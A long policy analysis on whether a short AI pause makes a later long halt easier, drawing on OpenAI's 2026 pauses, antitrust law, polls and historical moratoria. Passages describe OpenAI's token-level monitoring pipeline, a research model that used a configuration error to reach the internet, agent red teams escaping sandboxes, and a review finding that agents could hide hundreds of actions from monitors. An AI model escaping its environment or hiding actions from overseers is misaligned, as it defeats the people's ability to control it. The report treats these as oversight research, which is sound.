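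A White House official told Axios that the US government knew about the delay to Astra because OpenAI volunteered the information (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's two statements do not mention anyone outside the company checking that training had stopped. Satellite images and electricity records would have been poor evidence of a stop, because much of the company's other computing continued.

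The pause improved OpenAI's internal controls. The company put stronger barriers around programs written by AI and separated its riskier work from the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and stated reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute that it covers.

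OpenAI now has a procedure for stopping suspicious activity in about an hour. An outside inspector might be able to use the same system, but it detects activity such as data theft and unauthorised access. Engineers would have to adapt it to recognise a forbidden training run, and OpenAI would have to share the results with the inspector.

The pause also gives some evidence on how a company uses its engineers when training stops, a question that *Which of these tools need a pause to be built?* left open. OpenAI described substantial engineering work to make training safe enough to resume, and it moved safety research into the new environments first. It reported no work on proving to outsiders that a cluster was idle, which a long halt would require, but nobody had asked it for that proof.

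Restarting was slow. OpenAI's staff had to check each type of work individually, and four weeks after the July shutdown a significant number of jobs were still waiting. In Gan's model, delays like this shorten the period in which cooperation is possible. OpenAI was waiting for repairs. It could probably have restarted sooner if a rival had been about to overtake it, but it would then have been training with the weaknesses that had made it stop.

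Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments in 2026. Companies can adopt and abandon such restraints at will. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it rolled back that commitment in February, according to Axios.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

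During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network security. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

This resembles the adversarial testing that verification researchers want, and shows that a company can organise a demanding test in less than two weeks. But OpenAI ran the attack, designed the defence and judged the outcome itself, without an independent team like the one at Lucid's test site.

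OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A rival relying on OpenAI's public statements could therefore have wrongly believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force. Two governments keeping a six-month pause could not tolerate such a delay, because three weeks of unnoticed training would take up about an eighth of the pause.

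The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published findings from a pilot review they did inside OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

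The review is good evidence that outside access is useful, since the evaluators found problems in the monitoring that OpenAI's own account depends on. It also shows how little a single visit achieves, because once the evaluators had finished, they had to rely on OpenAI's statements about the repairs.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who stay inside a company could check such repairs themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged this kind of access in September, and by November evaluators were working inside Anthropic, according to Amodei. OpenAI had also let outsiders examine its systems in the pilot review, although a review is a smaller commitment than hosting evaluators permanently.

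Some of this access came before the pledges. In early August, the AI Futures Project already described METR's access to Anthropic's systems as similar to an employee's, though the group treats working inside the company as a step beyond having an employee's laptop. Many companies had also begun giving METR private information for its reports on frontier risk. So the pledges extended a practice that the pauses are unlikely to have started.

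Embedded evaluators could do a lot to enforce a pause inside the United States. If the government made companies spend all their compute serving customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, auditors would have to check that each company's customers were real and that it was not training on their data or buying AI-generated data from another firm. Either kind of data would let it prepare its next model during the pause. Even with perfect compliance, engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

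The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with this access, backed by government penalties, should be enough for domestic rules. The pledges provide the auditors but not the penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a violation but cannot stop it, and a company planning to break a halt could withdraw the invitation first. The group notes that creating an agency able to compel audits might require an act of Congress.

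All of the group's members favour starting a moderate form of pacing immediately to learn how to do it more strictly later, which is close to the argument for a short first pause. They also describe a milder alternative, in which the government tests ways of checking how companies use their compute without yet limiting it. Either approach would have taught outsiders more than OpenAI's pauses did, because someone other than the company would have had to do the checking.

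### The White House Accord

On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The one-page document calls for each company to adopt four layers of controls and audits. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the agreement does not legally require the companies to do anything. Its author led a team at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. When CFIUS lets a risky deal go ahead under conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

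The Accord fails this test because of its wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, so nobody could show that a company had broken its word. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The author also points out that the companies have the same commercial reasons as before to keep advancing capabilities, and compares the Accord with the more detailed voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

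The criticism is persuasive about enforcement. The Accord does not call for a pause, and it gives the government no way to find out whether a company has paused. It might still be useful if the companies adopt the audits anyway, because a later law could more easily require existing audits than create new ones.

### Why antitrust law makes joint pauses difficult

The companies' promise to hold regular meetings also raises a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In an analysis of Amodei's proposals, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement between AI companies to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output.

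Courts judge some such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Others are illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, whose only purpose is to limit production. If a court put an AI pause in this category, the companies could probably not defend it by proving that it made the world safer.

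The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on the form of the agreement. Companies that said they would "collectively slow capability development" would face much greater risk than companies that shared safety research and set their own schedules. But the safer version would not be a pause, because each company could still race. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law that shelters some joint research projects, offers only partial protection.

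Amodei's own suggestions include limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI. Companies might also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws by itself would have to undergo certain safety tests before development continued. Holland & Knight says each kind of coordination raises its own antitrust questions. Amodei himself says some of these measures would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

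This helps explain the form of the 2026 company pauses. Section 1 applies to agreements, so OpenAI could stop its own training without raising an antitrust issue. It could also give METR access, because METR is an evaluator and not a competitor. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to stop together and inspect each other, they would have learned much more about verifying a pause but risked prosecution or a lawsuit.

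A pause ordered by the government would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its competitors. So would a treaty between the United States and China that each government enforced at home. Antitrust law therefore mainly hinders companies that want to rehearse a joint pause before governments are ready to order one. Congress could remove this obstacle with a narrow exemption, and the companies would not have to pause first.

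## Does a first pause make a second one easier to obtain?

A first pause would probably make a second one easier if people thought the first achieved something, and harder if they thought it was pointless. There is little direct evidence about which is more likely. Research on other policies suggests that a short pause would create more determined opponents than supporters, unless companies and officials came to depend on the tools it left behind.

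### The case for going first

In *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (June 2026), Katja Grace responds to the many people who want to pause AI eventually, but not yet. She argues that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again, because a major obstacle to support is the feeling that a pause can't happen. She believes the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change AI's course. She also thinks it unwise to try something this important for the first time when it matters most.

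A participant in a separate forum discussion asked why there could be only one pause. If the first pause built infrastructure and set a precedent, a later one would be more likely and more useful.

Governments could build much of the infrastructure without pausing, as *Which of these tools need a pause to be built?* explains. Showing the public that a pause is possible seems harder to do without having one. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a partial test. The US government got Anthropic to disable two models within hours, and some readers of Grace's post concluded that it could also quickly stop development at the main American companies if it wanted to.

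But in September, three months after that order, Bessent still said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. An American pause can show that the government is able to stop American companies, but only a joint pause would answer Bessent's objection.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are weak evidence for Grace's view. The company stopped more of its work in September than in August, and did so promptly. But a security failure came before each pause, so OpenAI might have stopped in September even without the first pause.

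Another reader thought Grace had misidentified the obstacle. This reader said the obstacle is that few people believe AI will soon be dangerously powerful, though that is changing rapidly. If so, an uneventful six-month pause would persuade hardly anyone, while a serious accident would persuade many people with or without an earlier pause.

### Is there a limited supply of pauses?

Some people who would rather pause later think that pausing now would use up some of a limited opportunity to pause. One forum participant thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help significantly with the problems the pause was meant to address. If so, someone who expects only one chance to pause should save it until then.

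This argument often confuses two limited resources, one of which is a country's lead over its rivals. A country that pauses alone loses some of its lead because others keep working. On Gan's figures, a six-month pause would shrink a six-month American lead to about two and a half months. A second pause would start with that smaller lead unless American companies had rebuilt it.

A pause also depends on a limited supply of political will, meaning the readiness of voters, officials and companies to accept the losses that come with stopping. A first pause doesn't always reduce that supply. A government that wins one vote on a pause may find the next vote easier to win, or may find that its allies are unwilling to support another.

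| Who pauses | Effect on the lead | Whose political will it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Competitors catch up | Its managers and investors |
| The United States alone | China catches up | American politicians and voters |
| The United States and China together | Little change if both comply | Both governments |

A reader of Grace's post said that people who think a pause can last only a few months are usually thinking of the lead over competitors. The reader knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but would have to be short. *We're not ready*, an older essay, similarly supports an immediate worldwide pause but is less sure about a partial one.

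Most of the tool-building argument assumes an agreed pause between Washington and Beijing. The case for saving that kind of pause for later therefore rests on political will. It is also weaker for tool-building than for safety research, because inspectors can learn to count chips and read company logs without waiting for better AI models, although better models might help them search the logs.

It is unclear whether political will for a pause grows over time. One participant in the 2023 debate expected it to grow as evidence of danger accumulated, so a pause that began later could last longer. That participant preferred a conditional pause, which would start only when a model reached a set level of danger. This would be easier to pass into law, since companies would not have to stop anything they were already doing.

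Michael Dickens expects waiting to make a pause harder. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that an AI that could do most jobs as well as skilled people would be so profitable that companies would lobby intensely to keep improving it. It could also let a very small team do research that once took a group of specialists, so inspectors would find secret work harder to catch. A reader added that stock-market listings by AI companies would affect how hard a pause would be, presumably because many more investors would stand to lose money.

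Dickens says he might be wrong if AI takes people's jobs, because public anger could then outweigh the companies' financial interest in continuing. He hopes the anger will outweigh it, but doesn't think anyone should count on that.

### Discredit

People could remember a first pause as an overreaction, or as a waste of time even if the danger was real. The forum participant who wanted to save the budget worried about wasted time, and thought a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful.

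The charge of overreaction is hard to answer because a successful precaution and a needless one can look the same afterwards. In another 2023 exchange, a commenter said that people blame officials who prepare for a disaster that never arrives, even when the preparation was sensible given what the officials knew. The commenter thought this blame was stupid but expected politicians to take it into account.

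A reader who replied to Grace thought a pause could backfire if the immediate risk was low. A unilateral pause might let China catch up, or powerful interest groups might point out, probably correctly, that the pause had done little to reduce the risk. The reader was "basically 50-50" on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely.

Even odds do not mean that the expected effect is zero, because the possible gain and loss may differ in size. Let *s* be the chance that people judge the first pause worthwhile, *g* the chance of a successful long halt if they do, and *b* the chance if they don't. Then, in the notation of the first section,

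*p*₁ = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

The earlier example set *p*₀, the chance of success without a first pause, at 0.15. Suppose that a well-regarded pause raises this to 0.25, and a discredited one lowers it to 0.05. If *s* is 0.5, then *p*₁ is also 0.15, so the first pause does not improve the chance of success. If a discredited pause lowers the chance only to 0.10, *p*₁ is 0.175. These numbers are invented, but they show that supporters need to know how much damage a disappointing pause would do, as well as how likely one is.

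Nuclear history includes one clear but limited case of such damage. The collapse of the test moratorium in 1961 turned Kennedy against pauses without inspections, but not against a treaty.

One proposed remedy is to state the goals in advance, so that people can tell whether the pause succeeded. The commenter who suggested this was thinking of safety research, but the idea suits tool-building better, because it is hard to say how much alignment research counts as success. Two governments could, for example, promise to register every cluster above 100 H100s and to find at least half of the violations that they had secretly planted. Anyone could then compare the results with the promise.

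Published goals would also make failure visible. If inspectors found only one planted violation in ten, opponents would call the pause a waste of money. Engineers might consider the result very useful, since they would have learned about the weakness before a long halt depended on the inspections. Governments could reduce such criticism by promising only to run the tests and publish the results, not to reach a particular score.

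### Did COVID-19 leave societies better prepared?

In the longest argument under Grace's post, a reader doubted that doing something once always makes it easier to do again. The reader's example was the pandemic, since the politics of anti-pandemic measures might have left societies less prepared than they were in 2020. People had broadly agreed beforehand that such measures could be necessary, but many came to dislike them, and opponents had since had years to organise.

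Other readers raised three objections to the comparison. First, most people would hardly notice a halt to AI training, whereas lockdowns disrupted everyone's life. Second, a much deadlier virus would produce a faster response whatever people thought of the last response, and an AI system dangerous enough to require a second pause would also be more frightening than its predecessors. Third, the pandemic left useful tools, such as the experience of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped companies develop and produce vaccines quickly.

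The sceptical reader accepted much of this. On reflection, the reader thought COVID-19 had probably improved scientific knowledge and worsened public attitudes, but was much less sure what an AI pause would do. The reader thought that a first attempt generally makes a second easier if people agree, during the first and afterwards, that it was effective, fair and worthwhile.

Changes in American public health law support the more pessimistic half of that answer. Kaiser Health News found in 2021 that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers. Those states may have better vaccines and more experienced officials than in 2019, but their officials have less authority to order another shutdown. Similarly, an unpopular AI pause could leave a government with a good chip register and a law against using it to stop anyone from training.

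A six-month halt to training would leave existing AI services running and disrupt the public less than a lockdown, so people would have less reason to resent it. The losses would fall mainly on AI companies, their suppliers and their investors, who are far fewer than the general public but far better organised.

### Who would defend a pause afterwards?

Political scientists call a policy's effect on later politics "policy feedback". Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two main routes. A policy can give people money, jobs or other resources, which they use to defend it. It can also change what people believe about government and the world. Grace relies mostly on the second route, since she expects people to learn from a pause that they can influence technology.

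The resources a policy provides can lead people to defend it. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Louise Campbell showed how Social Security helped make older Americans one of the country's most politically active groups. It gave them a secure income and a strong reason to protect it. When politicians threatened to cut benefits, older people wrote to Congress.

An AI pause would create no comparable group, because nobody would receive a monthly cheque from it and its main benefit might be an accident that didn't happen. But a company with idle chips would know almost exactly how much money the pause had cost it.

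A policy can also turn people against it. *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), by Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, lists unexpected losses for organised groups as one cause. An American example is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which gave older people better health insurance but charged many of them a new tax. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

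Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is more encouraging for supporters of a pause. He found that reforms tend to last when businesses make investments that depend on them. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, the industry reorganised itself so thoroughly that deregulation became very difficult to reverse.

Chip tracking might last for a similar reason. A manufacturer that had redesigned its firmware to report each chip's location would have little reason to remove that feature, and might want competitors to face the same requirement. Auditing firms would want continued work for their staff. Six months is a short time for such investments, so companies are more likely to make them if they know from the start that reporting will continue after training resumes.

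However, these businesses would defend the tools but might oppose another pause, because an auditor that checks training runs earns nothing when there aren't any. Policy feedback therefore gives supporters more reason to hope that the register would survive than to hope that a second pause would be popular.

### What polls show about a pause

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% held this view in February 2026, before that year's pauses, while 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October and reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the figures were 64% and 8%.

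These figures are not evidence that the summer pauses changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters worded the question differently and 16% of Pew's respondents said they were unsure. At most, the results suggest that the pauses did not cause a large backlash or a large rise in concern.

Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in mid-September wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

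*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a Verasight survey from the summer of 2025 in which 67% favoured pausing the development of systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Only 36% strongly favoured it, and the question mentioned neither China nor any cost. Support might fall in a real campaign, when opponents would raise both.

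Concern about AI crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. The Los Angeles Times reported that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If Democrats passed a pause against Republican opposition, it could become a partisan symbol, as many COVID-19 measures did, and the next change of government might scrap both the pause and the verification and enforcement tools.

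### What if the campaign fails?

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, is more worried about what happens when people campaign for a pause than about what happens after one. In March 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on building data centres, he wrote in *Press Play To Continue* that he expected the idea to fail and leave AI politics in a worse state.

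Leicht first points out that support for drastic action came from the left of the Democratic Party and from populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley. He notes that ideas shared by those two groups have rarely won over the moderates whose votes a bill needs. Within hours of the proposal, moderate Democrats had called it "idiocy" and "China First". Condemning a pause now gave politicians who wanted to regulate AI an easy way to show that they weren't hostile to technology.

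Activists sometimes argue that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht doubts this works here, because he saw no moderates asking for a milder version of the same demand. That has partly changed. In July more than 1,200 AI company employees called for tools to pace development, and in September Amodei asked for a slowdown. But they are industry insiders, and Leicht was writing about members of Congress.

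A partial success might be worse than failure. Safety advocates would have to share the campaign with larger groups worried about jobs, electricity or the power of technology companies. Leicht expects such a coalition to take a quick domestic win before an election and put off the hard work of negotiating a treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries. This would be about the worst first pause for building verification and enforcement, because it would use up the American lead without getting any inspectors into China.

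He prefers to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and only later decide which further restrictions are necessary. Much of this would also help governments prepare for a halt.

The 2023 open letter is some evidence against his fear of lasting damage. It failed to produce a pause, and no catastrophe followed, yet calls to slow down were more common among AI companies and their employees three years later. Progress in AI probably contributed more to that increase than the letter did, but the letter's failure did not prevent later calls to slow down.

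The midterm elections have also changed Congress since Leicht wrote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. However, most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, some of the 56 Democrats have already rejected a moratorium, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Some voters who were worried about data centres may also have been thinking of electricity bills rather than AI itself.

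### Could a first pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared that nobody would end a pause. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

His main example of a temporary measure that lasted is Germany's nuclear moratorium. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut down its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023.

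Barnett thinks an AI pause would tend to continue for two reasons. First, if companies had to prove that a new system was safe before resuming, they might not manage it for decades, because a dangerous AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Second, a growing compute overhang would make governments more afraid to restart.

Germany is a less alarming precedent than it looks. The country had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of its reactors only shortly before the accident. The moratorium let her return to a policy that already had wide support. But the three freezes in *What did short nuclear freezes leave behind?* support the same conclusion as Barnett's example, since they all far outlasted their first terms.

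Other moratoriums did end, including two that Barnett himself mentions, the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research and the 2014 US pause on funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The government lifted the 2014 pause after three years, and Trump ordered a new one in May 2025. This is a rare example of a second pause following a first, but the argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is a much more obvious cause than the earlier pause.

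If politicians kept extending a short pause, governments would be in a long halt with tools that were good enough only for a short one. Supporters of a long halt should be wary of this, though some might welcome a pause that never ended because they wouldn't have to win a second political fight.

Barnett sees good monitoring tools as part of the danger. He argues that as training becomes cheaper, a lasting ban would require ever more intrusive monitoring, and probably a global police state. He accepts that this would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but does not think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough to justify it. Another participant replied that governments could instead ban research into better chips and algorithms, which would be much easier than building a police state. Such a ban would keep training expensive, but it would also restrict liberty. The treaty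 drafted by Scher and colleagues, for example, would stop people from publishing or teaching some kinds of AI research.

A reader of Grace's post objected that an agency whose only job is to prevent harm from a technology gets no credit for allowing it, so it will keep the technology paused. The reader thought this had happened with nuclear power. One way to reduce the problem would be to give inspectors no say over when a pause ends. Their job would be to report what the chips were doing, and they would still have that job after training resumed.

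Much also depends on how a pause is supposed to end. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the 2023 debate, one critic objected that it treated a pause as a temporary measure by a few countries, when supporters wanted a stopgap until stronger international regulation was ready. The essay's author saw no difference between the two. For Barnett's purposes they do differ, because a stopgap lasts as long as the negotiations do.

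Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by rushing through weak rules. If the law instead ended the pause on a set date unless Congress voted to renew it, legislators would at least have to take responsibility for any extension.

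## Can a successful short pause breed complacency?

A short pause that went well could make a later halt harder, but the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from other fields. Taking one precaution sometimes makes people less willing to support another, but often it doesn't. Pauses in virus research are a more specific warning, because years of weak oversight followed them.

Unlike discredit, complacency follows a pause that people think worked. It would lower *g* in the formula from *Does a first pause make a second one easier to obtain?*, where *g* is the chance of a successful long halt after a well-regarded first pause. In the milder example there, a fall in *g* from 0.25 to 0.20 would cancel the whole benefit of the first pause.

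Few writers on AI argue that a successful short pause could breed complacency. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists "Pause without progress creates complacency" in a table of arguments against pausing and rates its strength as moderate. That argument is about a pause that achieves little, but a pause that built good monitoring could also leave people overconfident.

### Three forms of complacency

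After a quiet six months, leaders might believe the danger has been dealt with. They might stop paying inspectors and let owners stop updating the chip register. If a more dangerous model appeared two years later, governments would have to count the chips again, and there would be many more to find. New problems can follow repairs quickly, as OpenAI found when it paused again 23 days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still monitoring its models, but a government that no longer had inspectors might miss such a problem.

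Leaders might instead accept that the danger remains but think they can stop again whenever they like. They would then let companies develop AI further before stopping them. Suppose the first pause took three months to negotiate, and officials plan to allow three months for the next one. If AI is advancing twice as fast by then, developers will make as much progress during the talks as they once made in six months. Dickens expects companies to resist a pause harder as AI becomes more profitable, so the talks may also take longer.

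This overconfidence would raise *n*, the probability that the world comes to need a long halt. The first section held *n* constant at 0.30. With the invented values used there, the chance that the world needs a halt and fails to get one is 25.5% without a first pause and 22.5% with one. But if overconfidence raised *n* above 0.34, the first pause would do more harm than good.

Finally, leaders might trust monitoring that rivals had little reason to evade. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival cheats during a six-month pause, and that good monitoring would catch cheating 90% of the time and poor monitoring 30% of the time. The chance of finding nothing is then 91% with good monitoring and 97% with poor monitoring. A government that was 50% sure its monitoring was good should therefore be about 48% sure after six months without detecting any cheating. If officials treated finding nothing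 as a successful test, they would enter a long halt with too much confidence, at a time when rivals were more tempted to cheat.

### Single action bias

The psychologist Elke Weber coined the term "single action bias" for people's tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even when further steps would protect them more. In a 1997 study, she found that Illinois farmers who worried about climate change might change how they farmed or priced their crops, or support government action, but rarely did more than one. James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber reported in 2004 that Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to use irrigation or crop insurance.

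These surveys can't show that the first step caused farmers to neglect the others, because a farmer with a full grain store may simply need less insurance.

Experiments give better evidence. In a 2017 study of more than 14,000 people in Japan, Seth Werfel asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima accident. Reporting this made them less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, published in 2019, on a cheap policy that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out. Introducing this policy reduced support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

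A 2025 study in PNAS Nexus had a similar result. According to Climate Adaptation Platform's *Mitigating the Gap Between People’s Actions and Climate Impacts*, people who were taught which personal choices do most to reduce emissions became less willing to vote, campaign or march about climate change.

Other studies have found little or no such effect. In a 2019 meta-analysis of many experiments, Alexander Maki and colleagues found that persuading people to take one environmentally friendly action slightly increased their intention to take others but had almost no effect on whether they took them. A 2021 paper that Weber herself co-wrote with Gregg Sparkman and Shahzeen Attari found that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

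The published studies may also exaggerate the effects, because journals prefer striking results. *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions* reviewed research on whether nudges and similar methods get people to act in more climate-friendly ways. It found a small average benefit, which fell to zero after a correction for publication bias. The paper didn't test single action bias, but research on that effect could have the same weakness.

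Most of these studies also surveyed ordinary people about small personal steps, which is very different from two governments negotiating over AI. The carbon tax experiments are the closest match, because a six-month pause would be a much smaller burden than a ten-year halt. They suggest that the pause would reduce support for the halt mainly if people thought the pause might be enough.

### Risk compensation

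Risk compensation means taking more risks because something has made them seem less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove safer cars more recklessly, so American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall. Popular Science's *Why so many climate adaptation schemes fail* gives a hypothetical example in which a higher bridge, meant to save lives during floods, encourages people to live closer to the river.

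In one of the best-known tests, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared Munich taxis that had anti-lock brakes with otherwise identical taxis that did not. Over three years the company's taxis had 747 accidents, and the two groups crashed about equally often. Observers who rode as passengers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply.

But many studies find no risk compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat belt use across the United States. They found that it reduced traffic deaths and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. A 2019 review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues covered 23 studies of bicycle helmets. Eighteen found no evidence that wearing one led to riskier behaviour, three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

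In a 2000 review, the traffic safety researcher James Hedlund listed four conditions that make risk compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk, and nobody tightly controls their behaviour.

AI companies would probably meet the first three conditions after a successful pause. Their managers would know that governments could stop them, and investors would still reward speed, so companies have more reason to compensate than cyclists do. Continued inspections could weaken the fourth condition. Compensation also often cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit, so the ability to stop AI development could leave the world safer even if developers took somewhat more risk because of it.

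### The year 2000 problem

Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. Little went wrong when the date came, although American intelligence agencies temporarily could not process images from some spy satellites. The US Senate committee on the problem called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), but many people came to remember Y2K as a false alarm.

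The economist John Quiggin made a serious case for the sceptics in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), pointing out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few major problems. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that all of it was. A bank with millions of accounts had more to repair than a small shop, and countries that started late could use fixes that others had already developed.

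An AI pause would be even harder to judge, because if every leading developer stopped, there would be no unpaused group for comparison. Leaders could claim that the danger had been small or that they had dealt with it, and either claim would be a reason to relax.

The year 2000 case shows that people can misread success, but not that they prepared less for later threats as a result. A partial test may come soon, because many older systems count time in a way that will fail on 19 January 2038. If their owners neglect the repairs because little went wrong in 2000, that would be much better evidence of complacency.

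### The moratorium on H5N1 research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for humans. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work. According to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, they wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of the research, and to give governments and funders time to review their policies.

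CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the researchers had planned to stop for 60 days but continued the moratorium for a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 of them declared it over, writing that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

The United States, which funded both teams, was still deciding how to fund such experiments and whether laboratories holding H5N1 should have to register and meet special security requirements. Fouchier said the researchers had not waited for the American rules because nobody knew how long those would take. He planned to restart, within weeks, the part of his work that the US government didn't fund, while Kawaoka had to wait.

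Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently compared the risks with the benefits. An editorial in Nature also regretted the lack of an independent assessment. But it credited the moratorium with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits, better explanations of laboratory safety and new guidelines from the World Health Organization.

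The people whose work the moratorium had stopped were also the ones who announced that it had achieved its aims. They may have been complacent, or may just have wanted to get back to work. Either way, a vague aim made it easy to declare success. An AI pause meant "to improve verification" would have the same weakness if companies could decide when verification had improved enough.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

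The end of the H5N1 moratorium did not prevent another pause. In October 2014, about 21 months later, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, says the pause affected 21 projects or awards. Officials later exempted some of them.

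Accidents probably did more to bring about this pause than the earlier moratorium did. In June 2014, government scientists mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government cold room. Both accidents made it harder to believe that laboratories had the danger under control, though neither involved the H5N1 experiments. A frightening AI accident might end complacency in the same way, if governments still had time to act.

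The government used the pause to design a review system, which began in December 2017. When a proposal seemed likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the funding agency would refer it to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The panel would weigh the risks and benefits and advise the agency.

The panel has reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record from ASPR, which coordinated the panel.

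| Referred | Project | Panel's view of the enhanced-pathogen work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu viruses could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | Only the other work funded |
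| 2024 | Details not public | Not acceptable as proposed | Not funded |

GAO gives a different account of the 2019 project, saying the panel found it acceptable with extra safety measures. In both accounts, the government did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work.

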